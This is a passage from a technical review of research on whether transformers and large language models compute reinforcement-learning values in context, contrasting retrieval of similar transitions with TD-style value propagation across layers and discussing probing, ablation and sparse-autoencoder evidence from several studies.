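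A low TD error shows only that neighbouring estimates are consistent with each other and with the rewards. The evaluation covered only the early steps of each episode, where rewards are small. In the Pick-Place domain, the best policy has an initial value of 1.52, which at γ = 0.9 corresponds to an average reward of about 0.15 per step. Even a network that always output zero would have small TD errors there.

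Later steps are left out because the values jump. In one Pick-Place episode, the TD error stayed near zero at first and later reached about 10, where values were around 100. A smooth kernel spreads the value on one side of a jump to the states on the other side, which is the same problem as with A and B, but in a continuous space.

Transfer between domains also depended on the kernel. Four domains worked with τ = 10, and a coefficient trained on one usually worked on the other three, although training on Pick-Place for too long made the errors diverge on Plate-Slide. Button-Press needed τ = 2.5, and transfer to and from it failed. Dividing τ by four raises every similarity score to the fourth power. Without normalisation, the scores also set the size of the update, so a coefficient that suits one domain can easily overshoot in another.

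### Retrieving first and propagating afterwards

A system can also perform retrieval and value propagation in separate stages. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* to learn policies from a fixed dataset. For each query, their system finds the transitions with the nearest states and puts them in a prompt. Linear attention layers with the weight pattern of Wang and colleagues then apply the Sarsa form of TD to those transitions to estimate Q(s,a).

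Both stages contributed to the results. Retrieving similar states gave better scores than retrieving random ones on 11 of 12 datasets. Increasing the number of layers from 4 to 20 generally helped, except on a hopping robot. A context of 20 transitions worked best overall, and longer ones brought in less relevant states. On a set of multi-step kitchen tasks, the method averaged 66.8, versus 55.8 for the best existing method. When the researchers replaced the linear layers with a standard transformer, most scores fell, in one case from 81.9 to 42.9.

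The layers can carry value only over short distances in these tasks, because one step moves the agent only slightly and the successors of the 20 nearest transitions are mostly close to the query as well. A reward hundreds of steps away isn't in the prompt, so adding layers can't retrieve it. The two-episode prompt has the same problem on a small scale. A system that kept only the two records nearest to s1 might keep those from s1 and s3 and lose the reward at the goal.

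Distant rewards must therefore reach the estimate through the weights. During training, the target for Q(s,a) is r + γV(s′), and the system calculates V(s′) from transitions retrieved separately around s′. Repeated updates can store long-range value in the learned features and attention weights. The final policy doesn't retrieve anything when it acts, so the scores measure how useful the value estimates were for training it.

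Xu and colleagues also found a realistic example of misleading similarity in data from a walking robot, where two groups of states had similar geometry but different long-term returns. They take this as a reason to fit a separate value function around each query. That works as long as the nearest states are comparable. On a hammering task with little data, the retrieved states were further away, and the method scored 3.7, while a standard method scored 7.2.

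### Learning to chain lookups

All the systems above had some of the chaining built in. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether an ordinary softmax transformer learns to chain lookups when trained only on the final answer. Each prompt contained five chains of the form A → B, B → C, with the links of different chains mixed together. Given one A, the network had to name the matching C. The labels changed in every prompt, so it couldn't memorise the links.

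Over about the first 400 training steps, a three-layer network learned to output one of the five Cs at random. Every B appears both at the end of one link and at the start of another, and the network cancelled these two appearances, which left only the Cs. Accuracy then jumped to nearly 100% at around step 800.

After the jump, the layers worked as follows:

- The first layer copied the start of each link into the record of its end.
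- In the second layer, the query A found the B whose record contained A, and copied that B.
- In the third layer, the query used B to find the matching C.

Guo and colleagues reproduced the jump in a model with only three parameters, one for the strength of each lookup. The model could not guess at random, and it showed no improvement before the jump. The jump is probably sudden because strengthening one lookup has almost no effect on the answer until the other two also work.

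This is good evidence that a network can learn chained retrieval without being trained on the intermediate steps. It also shows that a network can spend a long time using a cruder method that gives partly correct answers. In the two-episode prompt, a comparable shortcut would be to average the final rewards of both episodes and discount once. This gives 0.45, the same as backing up the average action, but doesn't require working out which states connect.

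The language model Llama-2-7B behaved much like the half-trained network. One distracting chain roughly halved the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, after which it answered correctly even with four. This suggests that the model learned a general procedure, though the evidence is behavioural.

The task is simpler than estimating values, because each B leads to only one C and there are no rewards to add up. The query also moves forward along the chain, whereas TD moves value backwards to every state. With a sharp kernel, however, a query that moved forward, split its attention among the possible next states and added the discounted rewards would reach the same number as TD after the same number of steps.

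### How far does information travel, and what does each item carry?

If retrieval and propagation lie on one scale, it is more useful to ask how many steps information travels and what each retrieved item carries than to ask which of the two a network performs. The number of layers doesn't determine the number of steps, because information can travel further per layer when the retrieved items carry more.

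In TD, an item carries a reward and an estimate for the next state, so each layer extends the reach by one step. Suppose instead that each record stores Rₘ(s), the expected discounted reward over the next m steps, and Pₘ(s,u), the probability of being in state u after them. One more lookup gives

R₂ₘ(s) = Rₘ(s) + γᵐ Σᵤ Pₘ(s,u) Rₘ(u)

and the probabilities combine in a similar way. The reach now doubles with each layer. Six layers would cover 32 steps, which at γ = 0.9 account for 97% of the total discount weight. Six layers of TD cover 47%. The price is that every record has to store a probability for each state.

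| What a retrieved item carries | Reach after L layers | Q(s1, right) after two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 1 step | 0 |
| Observed return | To the end of that episode | 0 |
| Reward and current estimate for the next state | L steps | 0.45 |
| Total reward and probabilities of later states | 2ᴸ⁻¹ steps | 0.45 |

Transformers can express this kind of doubling. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a chain of k lookups needs about log₂k + 2 layers, so about seven layers are enough for 32 lookups. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs a network whose records hold the set of places reachable from each point in a graph. Each additional layer looks up everything in the set at once, and a ten-layer network can search 129 steps ahead. The network only determines whether the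 target is within reach, and the paper's training result covers a two-layer version without this look-ahead.

Trained networks don't necessarily use the faster method. Guo and colleagues' network learned to do one lookup per layer, even though a theoretically more efficient scheme was available. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), networks that apply the same block of layers repeatedly could follow longer chains with every pass, reaching 25 steps by the tenth pass. The facts in that experiment were in the weights rather than the prompt.

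The retrieved items need not contain values either. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang, 2025) reports that a transformer trained on navigation-like tasks stored intermediate computations in its memory tokens and retrieved them when choosing an action. According to the paper, this process matched neither standard value learning nor standard planning.

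## What maze-solving transformers were found to do instead

Fang and Rajan trained a three-layer transformer on navigation tasks inspired by rodent behaviour, without designing it to match any theory. They then searched it for value estimates and signs of step-by-step planning, but found little of either. In open grids the model seems to work out the direction of the goal, and in branching mazes it seems to mark the transitions on the way to the reward.

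### The model and its tasks

The model is a small GPT-2 trained, like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, to predict the optimal action for a query state. Some environments are 5 × 5 gridworlds where the agent has to reach a rewarded cell. The others are tree-shaped mazes with a reward somewhere in the branches.

The model receives each state as a vector of numbers and is never given a map. The test environments use vectors it didn't see in training, so it can't have memorised what to do in a given state. It has to infer from the context how the states are connected. If neighbouring states have similar vectors, the vectors reveal part of the layout, so Fang and Rajan repeated their work with uncorrelated vectors. They also tried six layers instead of three. Their main conclusions held.

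They also trained Q-learning agents on the transitions in the transformer's context. These agents start with no knowledge of grids or mazes, so their performance indicates how much an ordinary learner can learn from the same data.

### What the model could do after one reward

Once the context contained a single reward, the transformer's return was close to the maximum. The Q-learning agents learned more slowly because they need repeated passes to propagate a new reward back to earlier states. But the transformer had trained on a large number of similar environments, so its speed is weak evidence of what it computes.

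In over 60% of gridworld runs, the model took a more direct route to the goal than its recorded experience had shown, compared with about 2% by chance. Suppose the only recorded route goes one cell north, two east and one south. Two steps east would also reach the goal, but the context has no record of going east from the start. In a table of Q-values, that move would still have its initial value of 0, while going north would have a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Q-learning would therefore take the detour, and so would an agent that copied the most similar past transition.

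Stitching doesn't help either, because it can only recombine recorded steps. To prefer the untried step, a learner has to know that going north, east, east and south leads to the same place as going east twice. The transformer could learn this in training because it holds in every gridworld.

### Looking for values

A network that chooses actions by their value should represent those values somewhere when it chooses. Fang and Rajan looked for these values with linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the network's activations. They show results for the query token, where the model produces its answer.

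In the gridworlds, the probes fitted the straight-line distance to the goal better than the true value. The two are easy to confuse, because both change as the agent approaches the goal, but they come apart in particular cells. Put the goal in a corner, with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9:

| Position relative to the goal | Steps to the goal | True value | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
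| 2 across, 2 up | 4 | 0.73 | 2.8 |
| 4 across, 0 up | 4 | 0.73 | 4.0 |
| 3 across, 3 up | 6 | 0.59 | 4.2 |

A network that represents value should represent the first two cells similarly, while one that represents straight-line distance should represent the last two similarly. The representations fit distance better, which suggests that any success in predicting value came largely from value's correlation with geometry.

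In the mazes, the probes could detect value only near the reward, within two to three steps according to the main text and one to two according to an appendix. The model also chose well from further away, so its choices there must have depended on something other than a value these probes could detect.

The three-layer model earned a near-maximal return in deeper mazes, which a three-layer TD network couldn't have done. TD carries a reward back at most one step per layer, so the network would have no information about value more than three steps from the reward, and no basis for choosing a move there. This limit could reasonably explain why the model also lacked that information, but not how it earned its return. The six-layer model had room for twice as many backups, but Fang and Rajan didn't conclude that it used them.

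### Looking for a plan

A network could also choose good actions without stored values by chaining lookups from the query state to the reward at each decision. Its choice should then depend on the transitions along that route.

Fang and Rajan tested this in two ways, and neither supported a step-by-step simulation along the path. Attribution methods estimate how much each token in the context contributed to the chosen action. Attention ablation prevents the model from attending to selected tokens to see whether the action changes. In the last layer, the query needed to attend only to the tokens that contained the query state, even when the reward was several steps away in the maze.

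### The direction of the goal

For the gridworlds, Fang and Rajan infer that the model computes the angle from the query state to the goal. If the goal is dx cells to the east and dy cells to the north, the angle measured from due east is

θ = atan2(dy, dx)

and the model can take the move whose direction is closest to θ. For a goal three cells east and one north, θ is about 18°, so the closest move is east. In an open grid this rule never fails. The closest move always runs along the larger of the two gaps, which can't be zero unless the agent is already at the goal, so every move brings the agent one step nearer.

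The rule also explains the shortcuts, since it doesn't depend on which routes the context contains. It doesn't use value either, so it gives the same move for two cells in the same direction from the goal, although one may have a much higher value than the other.

The rule requires a position for each state, which the state vectors don't directly provide. Fang and Rajan describe two processes that provide it. As the model reads the context, its representations come to reflect the structure of the environment. Representations from different environments also align, even though their states have different vectors. A single rule for turning positions into moves can then work in all the gridworlds.

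With uncorrelated state vectors, the model can work out positions only from the transitions. A recorded step east shows that the second state is one column to the right of the first, and a chain of recorded steps can locate every state the agent has visited. So the model may well link transitions in gridworlds too, but it uses the links to work out positions, and the reward only to identify which position is the goal.

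Being able to read a map from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that language models reliably continued a random walk when they had to do so immediately, but struggled when the walk appeared in the user's prompt and the answer came later. The paper describes the representations learned in context as largely inert. Fang and Rajan's model earned high returns and took shortcuts in gridworlds, which is evidence that it used its map in some way. They infer that it used the angle rule, but other functions of the same positions would select the same moves.

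### Marking the path in a maze

Knowing the direction to a place helps little in a tree-shaped maze, because the route may lead back through the root even when the place is nearby. But if the query state lies on the path from the root to the reward, the best action is simply the next step along that path. From anywhere else, the best action is to go back towards the root.

Fang and Rajan infer that the model tags the stored transitions that lie on the path from root to reward. By the last layer, the query has only to look at the transitions that contain its own state and check for a tag. Take a small maze in which the root leads left to A and right to B, A leads left to C and right to D, and the reward is at D:

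| Query state | Rewards recorded for moves onward | Tagged move | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | left 0, right 0 | left | left |
| A | left 0, right 1 | right | right |
| B | no reward | none | back |
| C | no reward | none | back |

At the root, both moves earned a reward of 0, so the raw records give no reason to prefer left. A model that retrieved these records unchanged from the prompt would have to guess. The tag distinguishes the two moves, and it depends on a reward two steps away.

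The back-to-the-root rule is also a reason not to judge such a model by the share of states in which it picks the right action. A binary maze with six levels of branching has 127 states. If the reward is at the end of a branch, 7 of them are on the path to it, and the best move from the other 120 is back. A model that always went back would be right in 94% of states but would never reach the reward from the root. Near-maximal return is better evidence, because the agent must also make the few difficult choices correctly.

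### Is this retrieval or propagation?

In the maze tasks, earlier layers passed path information into the tokens before the query read them, so the last layer's lookup returned information that no individual record contained. Someone who examined only the last layer would probably conclude that the model was just retrieving a stored record.

The tags also resemble a very coarse kind of value. For moves that lead away from the root, one can define them by a rule much like a backup:

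T(s,a) = 1 if s′ contains the reward, and otherwise the largest T(s′,a′)

Here a′ ranges over the moves that lead further from the root, and T is 0 where there are none. This is a Q-learning backup with γ = 1, a single reward of 1 and no way to turn back. It gives the right action at every junction in a tree, but it ignores the distance to the reward, and the true values along the path differ because of that distance. Probes for discounted value could therefore fail even though information about the reward had reached the root.

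Still, tags can't always replace values. Suppose one branch leads to a reward of 1 in two steps and another to a reward of 2 in six. At γ = 0.9 the branches are worth 0.90 and 1.18, so the distant reward is better. At γ = 0.8 they are worth 0.80 and 0.66, so the nearer reward is better. A model that only marked paths to rewards would mark both branches and couldn't choose between them. The maze-solving model had only one reward to find, so it never had to make this comparison.

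The maze model appears to carry information across linked transitions and store the result where a later lookup can retrieve it. This isn't value propagation in the strict sense, but it goes well beyond finding the most similar transition, and that matters more for the dispute than the failure of the value probes.

### Similar mechanisms in other networks

Fang and Rajan infer the tagging but don't trace how each tag forms. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) traced a closely related mechanism in more detail in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a 16-node binary tree to a given goal, and it solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. The first layer joins the two ends of each link into one token. The later layers work back from the goal, each finding the link that leads to the current node and moving one level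 up the tree.

To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the output of an attention head between two trees that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head only records that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five links, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores these partial paths in other tokens of the prompt, and joins them at the final position. When that isn't enough, it falls back on a rule of thumb about which children of the current node are dead ends. As in Fang and Rajan's mazes, the network uses the prompt's tokens as working memory to store pieces of a route. The task has no rewards to discount, so the network doesn't need to compute values.

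If the reward were six steps from the root, Fang and Rajan's three-layer model would have too few layers to reach it by climbing one level per layer. Joining partial paths takes fewer layers. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) found that trained networks store in each node's token the set of nodes reachable from it, and merge these sets layer by layer. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer, as in the hand-built networks discussed earlier.

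The format of the prompt also matters. Ma and Sojoudi prove that when the two ends of a link are separate tokens, a single attention layer needs a size that grows with the square of the number of nodes to find where a link leads. With two layers, nearly linear growth is enough. A model that receives complete transitions doesn't need a layer to join the ends. But the tags must still be in place before the last layer, and two rounds of doubling cover only four steps, so a six-step path would need further help, perhaps from similar vectors for neighbouring states.

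### An earlier network that did build a value map

Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an older study, *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (2020). They trained an agent that applies the same self-attention step repeatedly to its stored transitions. One of its tasks was to navigate unfamiliar neighbourhoods made from street photographs. In a city it had not visited in training, it reached 28.7 goals per episode, while earlier agents with a memory reached at most 14.5.

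Ritter and colleagues then froze the agent and trained a decoder to predict the distance from any state to the goal. After one round of attention, the decoder was accurate only near the goal. With each further round, up to six, the accurate region spread outwards. Value estimates spread in the same way in value iteration, which applies a backup like Q-learning's to every state in turn.

Several differences could explain the contrast. Ritter and colleagues' attention module doesn't receive the agent's current state until it has finished, so its output has to be useful for every state the agent might be in, and a map of distances is a natural way to achieve that. They also trained the agent to output a value estimate. And street networks have no common geometry as simple as a grid or a tree. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

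The decoders differed too. Ritter and colleagues used a small neural network, which can find information that a linear probe would miss. But in Fang and Rajan's gridworlds, such a decoder could calculate the number of steps from the positions of the query and the goal, so it would seem to find a value that the model had never computed. The outward spread is better evidence than the decoding, because a decoder of the same size did better when given the output of more rounds.

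### How far the findings reach

The most specific gap in the case against values is that Fang and Rajan probed for them at the query token, although by their own account the important computation in the mazes happens at the stored transitions. The model might compute values there and convert them into a preferred direction before the information reaches the query. Linear probes could also miss values that the model represents in a curved or distributed way. Finding values in either case would contradict the claim that the model doesn't use them, but would be compatible with the tagging account.

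The training target is another reason for caution. A model trained to output only the best action can discard anything that doesn't affect that choice, including how much each action is worth. Not finding values in such a model is therefore weak evidence that they are absent from a transformer trained to output them, such as the TD networks of Wang and colleagues.

The environments also suit the strategies unusually well. The angle rule would fail if a wall stood between the agent and the goal, and a maze with loops could contain two tagged routes of different lengths. Kim, He and colleagues found that such regularity affects what a network learns. In simple random graphs, finding the right move usually requires looking only one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them failed when it had to search further. A network trained on graphs designed to make such heuristics useless performed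 almost perfectly, though training became harder as the graphs grew.

Even on small grids, models don't always learn a map. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on 4 × 4 grids whose cells had new names each time. A model that learned to continue random walks did develop clear coordinates. By its eighth layer, it could complete loops of 4 to 12 steps even after the researchers erased the activations of all the earlier direction words.

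Models that learned to produce shortest paths developed no such map and kept relying on the direction words in every layer. One of them was perfect on the kind of walk it had trained on, but found only 3.6% of the straight paths between opposite edges of a 5 × 5 grid. A model that computed the angle to the goal should have found these paths easily.

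## Evidence from large language models

Large language models are not trained to estimate values from transitions in a prompt, so any method they use to do this is a by-product of learning to predict text. Researchers have studied that method by building agents that use a model's predictions, and by searching a model's activations for the quantities that TD learning computes.

### A language model as the simulator

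Policy iteration alternates between estimating the values of a policy and switching to the actions with the highest estimates. *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (Brooks, Walls and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that estimates Q(s,a) from an episode simulated by a language model, which never outputs a value itself. The episode begins with action a in state s. At each step, the model predicts whether the episode ends, the reward and the next state from a prompt containing past transitions with the same action. It predicts the agent's action in the next state from a prompt containing stretches of the agent's recent episodes. Ordinary code then adds up the predicted rewards, discounting later ones, to get the estimate.

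The agent takes the action with the highest total. Comparing three actions over eight simulated steps requires 96 predictions per decision. The agent then adds the new episode to the record, so later simulations imitate a slightly better policy.

Delayed reward therefore enters the value estimate through a loop outside the network. In each forward pass, the model only has to predict what follows one state and action, and good retrieval could be enough for that.

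The six tasks were small. In the chain task, the agent moves along eight numbered states and earns 1 if it chooses "try goal" in state 4. A second version adds a random number to each observation as a distraction. The other four were a 3 × 3 maze with obstacles, a game of catching a falling ball, a simplified Space Invaders, and a task in which the agent must bring a moving point to rest near the middle of a line.

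Brooks and colleagues compared GPT-J, InCoder, OPT-30B and two versions of Codex, an early OpenAI model for program code. Only the larger Codex learned consistently, and the others performed much worse on every task except the basic chain. Codex's prompts also included hints, such as whether the current state of the chain equalled the goal state, and without them the agent did not match the full method on all six tasks.

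The agent's mistakes show how much its estimates depended on the simulated actions. In one simulation from state 5 of the chain, Codex correctly predicted that going left leads to state 4, but then moved right instead of trying the goal. The code therefore estimated the value of going left as 0, although with γ = 0.8 the value is 0.8 if the agent acts well afterwards.

### Replacing the model with a search

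Brooks and colleagues tested whether the language model contributed more than lookup by replacing it with a search of the agent's own history. This baseline predicts the result of an action by repeating the outcome of the most recent transition with the same state and action. It predicts the next action by repeating what the agent did on its most recent visit to the state. If it finds no match, the simulation stops.

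This baseline can stitch. In the two-episode prompt, it starts from (s1, right) and retrieves a reward of 0 and a move to s2. The most recent visit to s2 was in episode 2, where the agent went up, so the baseline goes up and retrieves a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the code returns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the value that a single lookup misses. If the episodes were in the opposite order, the baseline would copy the move to the dead end and return 0. Repeated retrieval across layers works on the same principle, but here a program repeats the retrieval.

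Brooks and colleagues compare the agents by plotting their regret, the shortfall from the optimal return, averaged over four runs per task. Only the agent with the language model learned good policies on all six tasks. They attribute this to its ability to generalise to states and actions it hasn't yet seen.

That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out retrieval by similarity. The baseline accepts only exact matches, although one caption calls it "Nearest Neighbor". In the chain with the distracting number, each of the eight true states appears in eight forms, and the baseline treats them all as different. In the moving-point task, the starting position is continuous, so exact repeats are rare. A lookup that accepted similar states would avoid much of this difficulty.

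The Space Invaders task gives better evidence that the full method does more than copy whole successful episodes. Another baseline acted at random until it had succeeded three times, then prompted the language model to imitate its successful episodes. By the end of training, this baseline had shot down both aliens only once or twice. The full method learned to shoot down one alien, then both. But it improved by comparing totals that the code had computed, so the improvement isn't evidence that Codex computed values itself.

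### Looking for TD errors inside Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for value computations within the forward pass of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model has 80 blocks of layers, which pass along a vector of 8,192 numbers for each token. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite such vectors as combinations of a few features from a large set, and these features are often easier to interpret than the individual numbers in the vector. They trained a separate autoencoder for each block and task, and checked whether any feature rose and fell with the Q-values or TD errors of a Q-learning algorithm on the same data.

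In the first task, Llama chose left or right to reach a state called "apple" or "orange", and then chose left or right again for a reward. The first choice earned no reward. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random actions in the first seven episodes of each run. It did clearly better than chance and often found the best path, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

Demircan and colleagues then fitted several simple models to Llama's choices. A lower score means a better fit:

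| Model of Llama's choices | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,729 |
| Q-learning with γ = 0, which learns only immediate rewards | 2,864 |
| Repeating the most frequent past actions | 5,745 |

The gap between the first two models is 1.35 per run, so the choices in an average run were about four times as likely under Q-learning as under the other model. A fourth model, which favours the actions from the best episode so far, also fitted worse than Q-learning.

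This is good evidence that Llama took delayed rewards into account, but the task can't show that it used backups. Suppose left leads to a state where the two actions earn 2 and 9, and right leads to one where they earn 5 and 6. Once the agent has tried all four paths, a table of the best return after each action, as in episodic control, gives 9 for left and 6 for right. Q-learning with γ = 0.99 converges to 8.91 and 5.94, so both methods rank the first moves the same way. Each second-stage state can be reached by only one first move, so the agent can't stitch parts of different paths into a new one. Demircan and colleagues also did not fit a model that stores returns for each action.

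In a second task, Llama read the history of a Q-learning agent in a 5 × 5 grid and predicted its actions. The agent received +1 at the goal and −1 for every other step. Llama's predictions improved as the history grew and were better with the true rewards than with random ones. Removing the rewards made no difference while the agent was exploring, but somewhat reduced accuracy after that. Reversing their signs had an even smaller effect. Much of Llama's success could therefore come from copying what the agent did on earlier visits to the same cell, which works well once the agent has settled on a route.

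The best-episode model also predicted the agent's actions well in this grid. To distinguish its predictions from Llama's, Demircan and colleagues used a 7 × 7 grid with a new starting cell in each episode. Llama still learned to predict the actions, whereas the best-episode model stayed near chance. In cells the agent had previously reached only from other starting points, the best-episode model's predictions were random, while Llama's were close to the agent's actual policy. This rules out a very limited kind of lookup, but a retriever that matched the current cell to any earlier visit could also have used those visits.

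The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk of 401 words on a graph with three clusters of five words each, and predicted the next word. Every word had four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy was 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%. Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's features with the successor representation, a table M(s,s′) of the expected number of visits to s′ on a walk from s, with later visits discounted. TD learning can estimate this table by treating each visit to s′ as a reward.

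### What a correlation with TD error leaves open

In the two-choice task, a feature in block 34 correlated best with TD error, at 0.58. It also jumped when the experimenters changed the rewards or the destinations of the first move partway through a run, as a TD error should. In the grid task, several features had correlations of at least 0.75. In the graph task, the highest correlations were 0.62 for the successor representation and 0.60 for its TD error. Alternative signals based on one-step transition probabilities reached 0.49 and 0.18.

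A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variance, so other explanations remain plausible. An unexpected reward produces a large TD error, but it also differs from the rewards in similar past transitions. A feature that compared the latest reward with the average reward retrieved from those transitions would also rise sharply, without using the value of any later state. Demircan and colleagues tested the error of a learner with γ = 0, which makes a comparison of this kind. In the grid task, this error also correlated strongly with Llama's features, though usually less strongly than the full TD error did.

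Demircan and colleagues also defined TD error fairly flexibly. For the two-choice task, they averaged it over the last four transitions, partly because this fitted Llama's activations well. For the other tasks, they averaged it over the entire history so far. Such averages change slowly and tend to shrink as the learner's estimates improve. A feature that only tracked how familiar the environment had become could follow the same trend. The study's control, a Q-learner trained on random rewards, doesn't rule this out, because its errors have no reason to shrink in the same way.

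Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the analysis with Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Neither model played the two-choice task as well as Llama, and Q-learning predicted their choices less well, but their features correlated with values and TD errors about as strongly as Llama's did. Demircan and colleagues present this as evidence that the findings generalise. The results also mean that a model can have TD-like features without being good at choosing actions.

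### What suppressing the features adds

To test whether Llama used these features, Demircan and colleagues changed them during the tasks. Setting the feature in block 34 to zero reduced Llama's returns in the two-choice task and made its choices less like those of a Q-learner. In the grid task, suppressing four TD-like features in different blocks clearly worsened Llama's predictions, while suppressing the features least correlated with TD error in the same blocks had very little effect. In the graph task, suppressing one feature in block 64 lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and distorted how the next block represented the clusters.

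These interventions are the strongest part of the study because they show that the features affect behaviour, which correlations alone could not establish. The control suppressions also went through the autoencoder, so its imperfect reconstruction of Llama's activations does not by itself explain the damage.

However, the feature in block 34 could affect play without being an error signal. If it carried information about recent rewards, a system that retrieved past returns would also play worse without it. The controls do little to rule this out, because a feature with almost no correlation to TD error may carry little information about the task. A feature that tracked recent rewards but not TD errors would have been a stronger control.

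Demircan and colleagues also multiplied the block 34 feature by −10, after which later blocks correlated less with Q-values and TD errors. This fits the idea that the feature helps to update values, but so large a change could disrupt many computations. If the model uses TD learning, a higher error after one transition should increase its later preference for the action that caused it, and affect its preference for unrelated actions much less. The experiment doesn't test this, because it suppressed the feature before every choice.

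They leave open how these features arise, and ask whether induction heads, which find an earlier match and copy what followed it, could produce them. A dispute about a simpler task suggests this is a serious possibility.

### Does a map in the activations drive prediction?

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a 4 × 4 grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words visited by a random walk on it. They averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. Walks on rings and hexagonal lattices also produced plots with those shapes.

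They measured the match with the graph's Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is the average activation for word i. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Park and colleagues took this to suggest that the model first learns the graph's structure and then uses it to predict valid steps.

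They considered copying as an alternative. If a model can copy a neighbour as soon as a word has appeared once, they reasoned, its accuracy should follow the probability that the word is somewhere in the context:

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

Here n is the number of words in the graph and l is the length of the context. For 25 words, p reaches 87% after 50 steps. The model improved more slowly, and a version of the formula that required two appearances didn't fit either. But both formulas assume that copying works perfectly once the threshold is reached, and a lookup that becomes reliable only after many examples would also improve slowly. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the task on models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters. It uses such reference points only to mark when copying a known successor becomes possible.

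Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model predicts the next word by copying and that the map is a side effect. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so any word that followed the current one earlier is a valid prediction. Induction heads can find such words with the help of previous-token heads, which copy information about each word into the position after it. Arditi switched off the heads that did this most strongly in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much probability the model gave to valid neighbours:

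| Heads switched off | Probability on valid neighbours | Grid still visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | yes |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | no |

In the third row, the model still had a grid-like map after losing most of its ability to predict valid steps, so the map isn't enough for good prediction.

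Arditi also offers an explanation for the map. Previous-token heads mix each word's representation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Over many visits, a word's average representation becomes a blend of itself and its neighbours:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i)

When Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors, the shapeless plot became a clear 4 × 4 grid. Arditi acknowledges that real heads do something more complicated than adding two vectors. The simple account also doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in a long context, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

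### A side effect that still matters

Two interventions suggest that the model makes some use of the map. Park and colleagues changed the two main coordinates of the current word's activation to match those of another word. In the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three coordinates raised this to 68%. Park and colleagues describe the causal relationship as strong but incomplete.

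Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three directions that held most of the map. The probability the model assigned to valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions had no effect. Ransome also combined this with Arditi's intervention, switching off 32 previous-token heads. Switching off the heads alone reduced the probability to 28%, and removing the map directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help the model predict.

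Both results are compatible with lookup. An induction head matches the current word with earlier records using information that previous-token heads stored in them, and the same information produces the map. Removing the map's directions could therefore damage the information that the lookup needs. Likewise, if a word's activation moves towards that of another word, a lookup that uses the changed activation as its query should retrieve the other word's successors. The interventions show that information in those directions affects prediction, but not that the model computes which words are adjacent from their positions on a map.

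A task that can't be solved by copying is more revealing. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* gave models a random walk on a grid of words, followed by examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two cells below it. Those two words are never adjacent in the walk, so a model can't answer by copying the word that came next. The best open models were right about 40% of the time on a 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule explains only part of their failure.

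The same study tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025 that reason in text before they answer, along with smaller versions of both. They did better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models made almost no mistakes when given the coordinates. Newer models may do better. A model that reasons in writing can also follow links one at a time in its own text, as Brooks and colleagues' agent did with a program, so its success would not show that one pass through the network builds a usable map.

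### Value-like features face the same doubt

The neighbour-mixing argument applies almost directly to the successor representation that Demircan and colleagues found in Llama. Let P be the table of transition probabilities for the random walk. One round of mixing multiplies the word vectors by I + P, where I leaves each vector unchanged. Two rounds multiply them by I + 2P + P². The successor representation is

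M = I + γP + γ²P² + …

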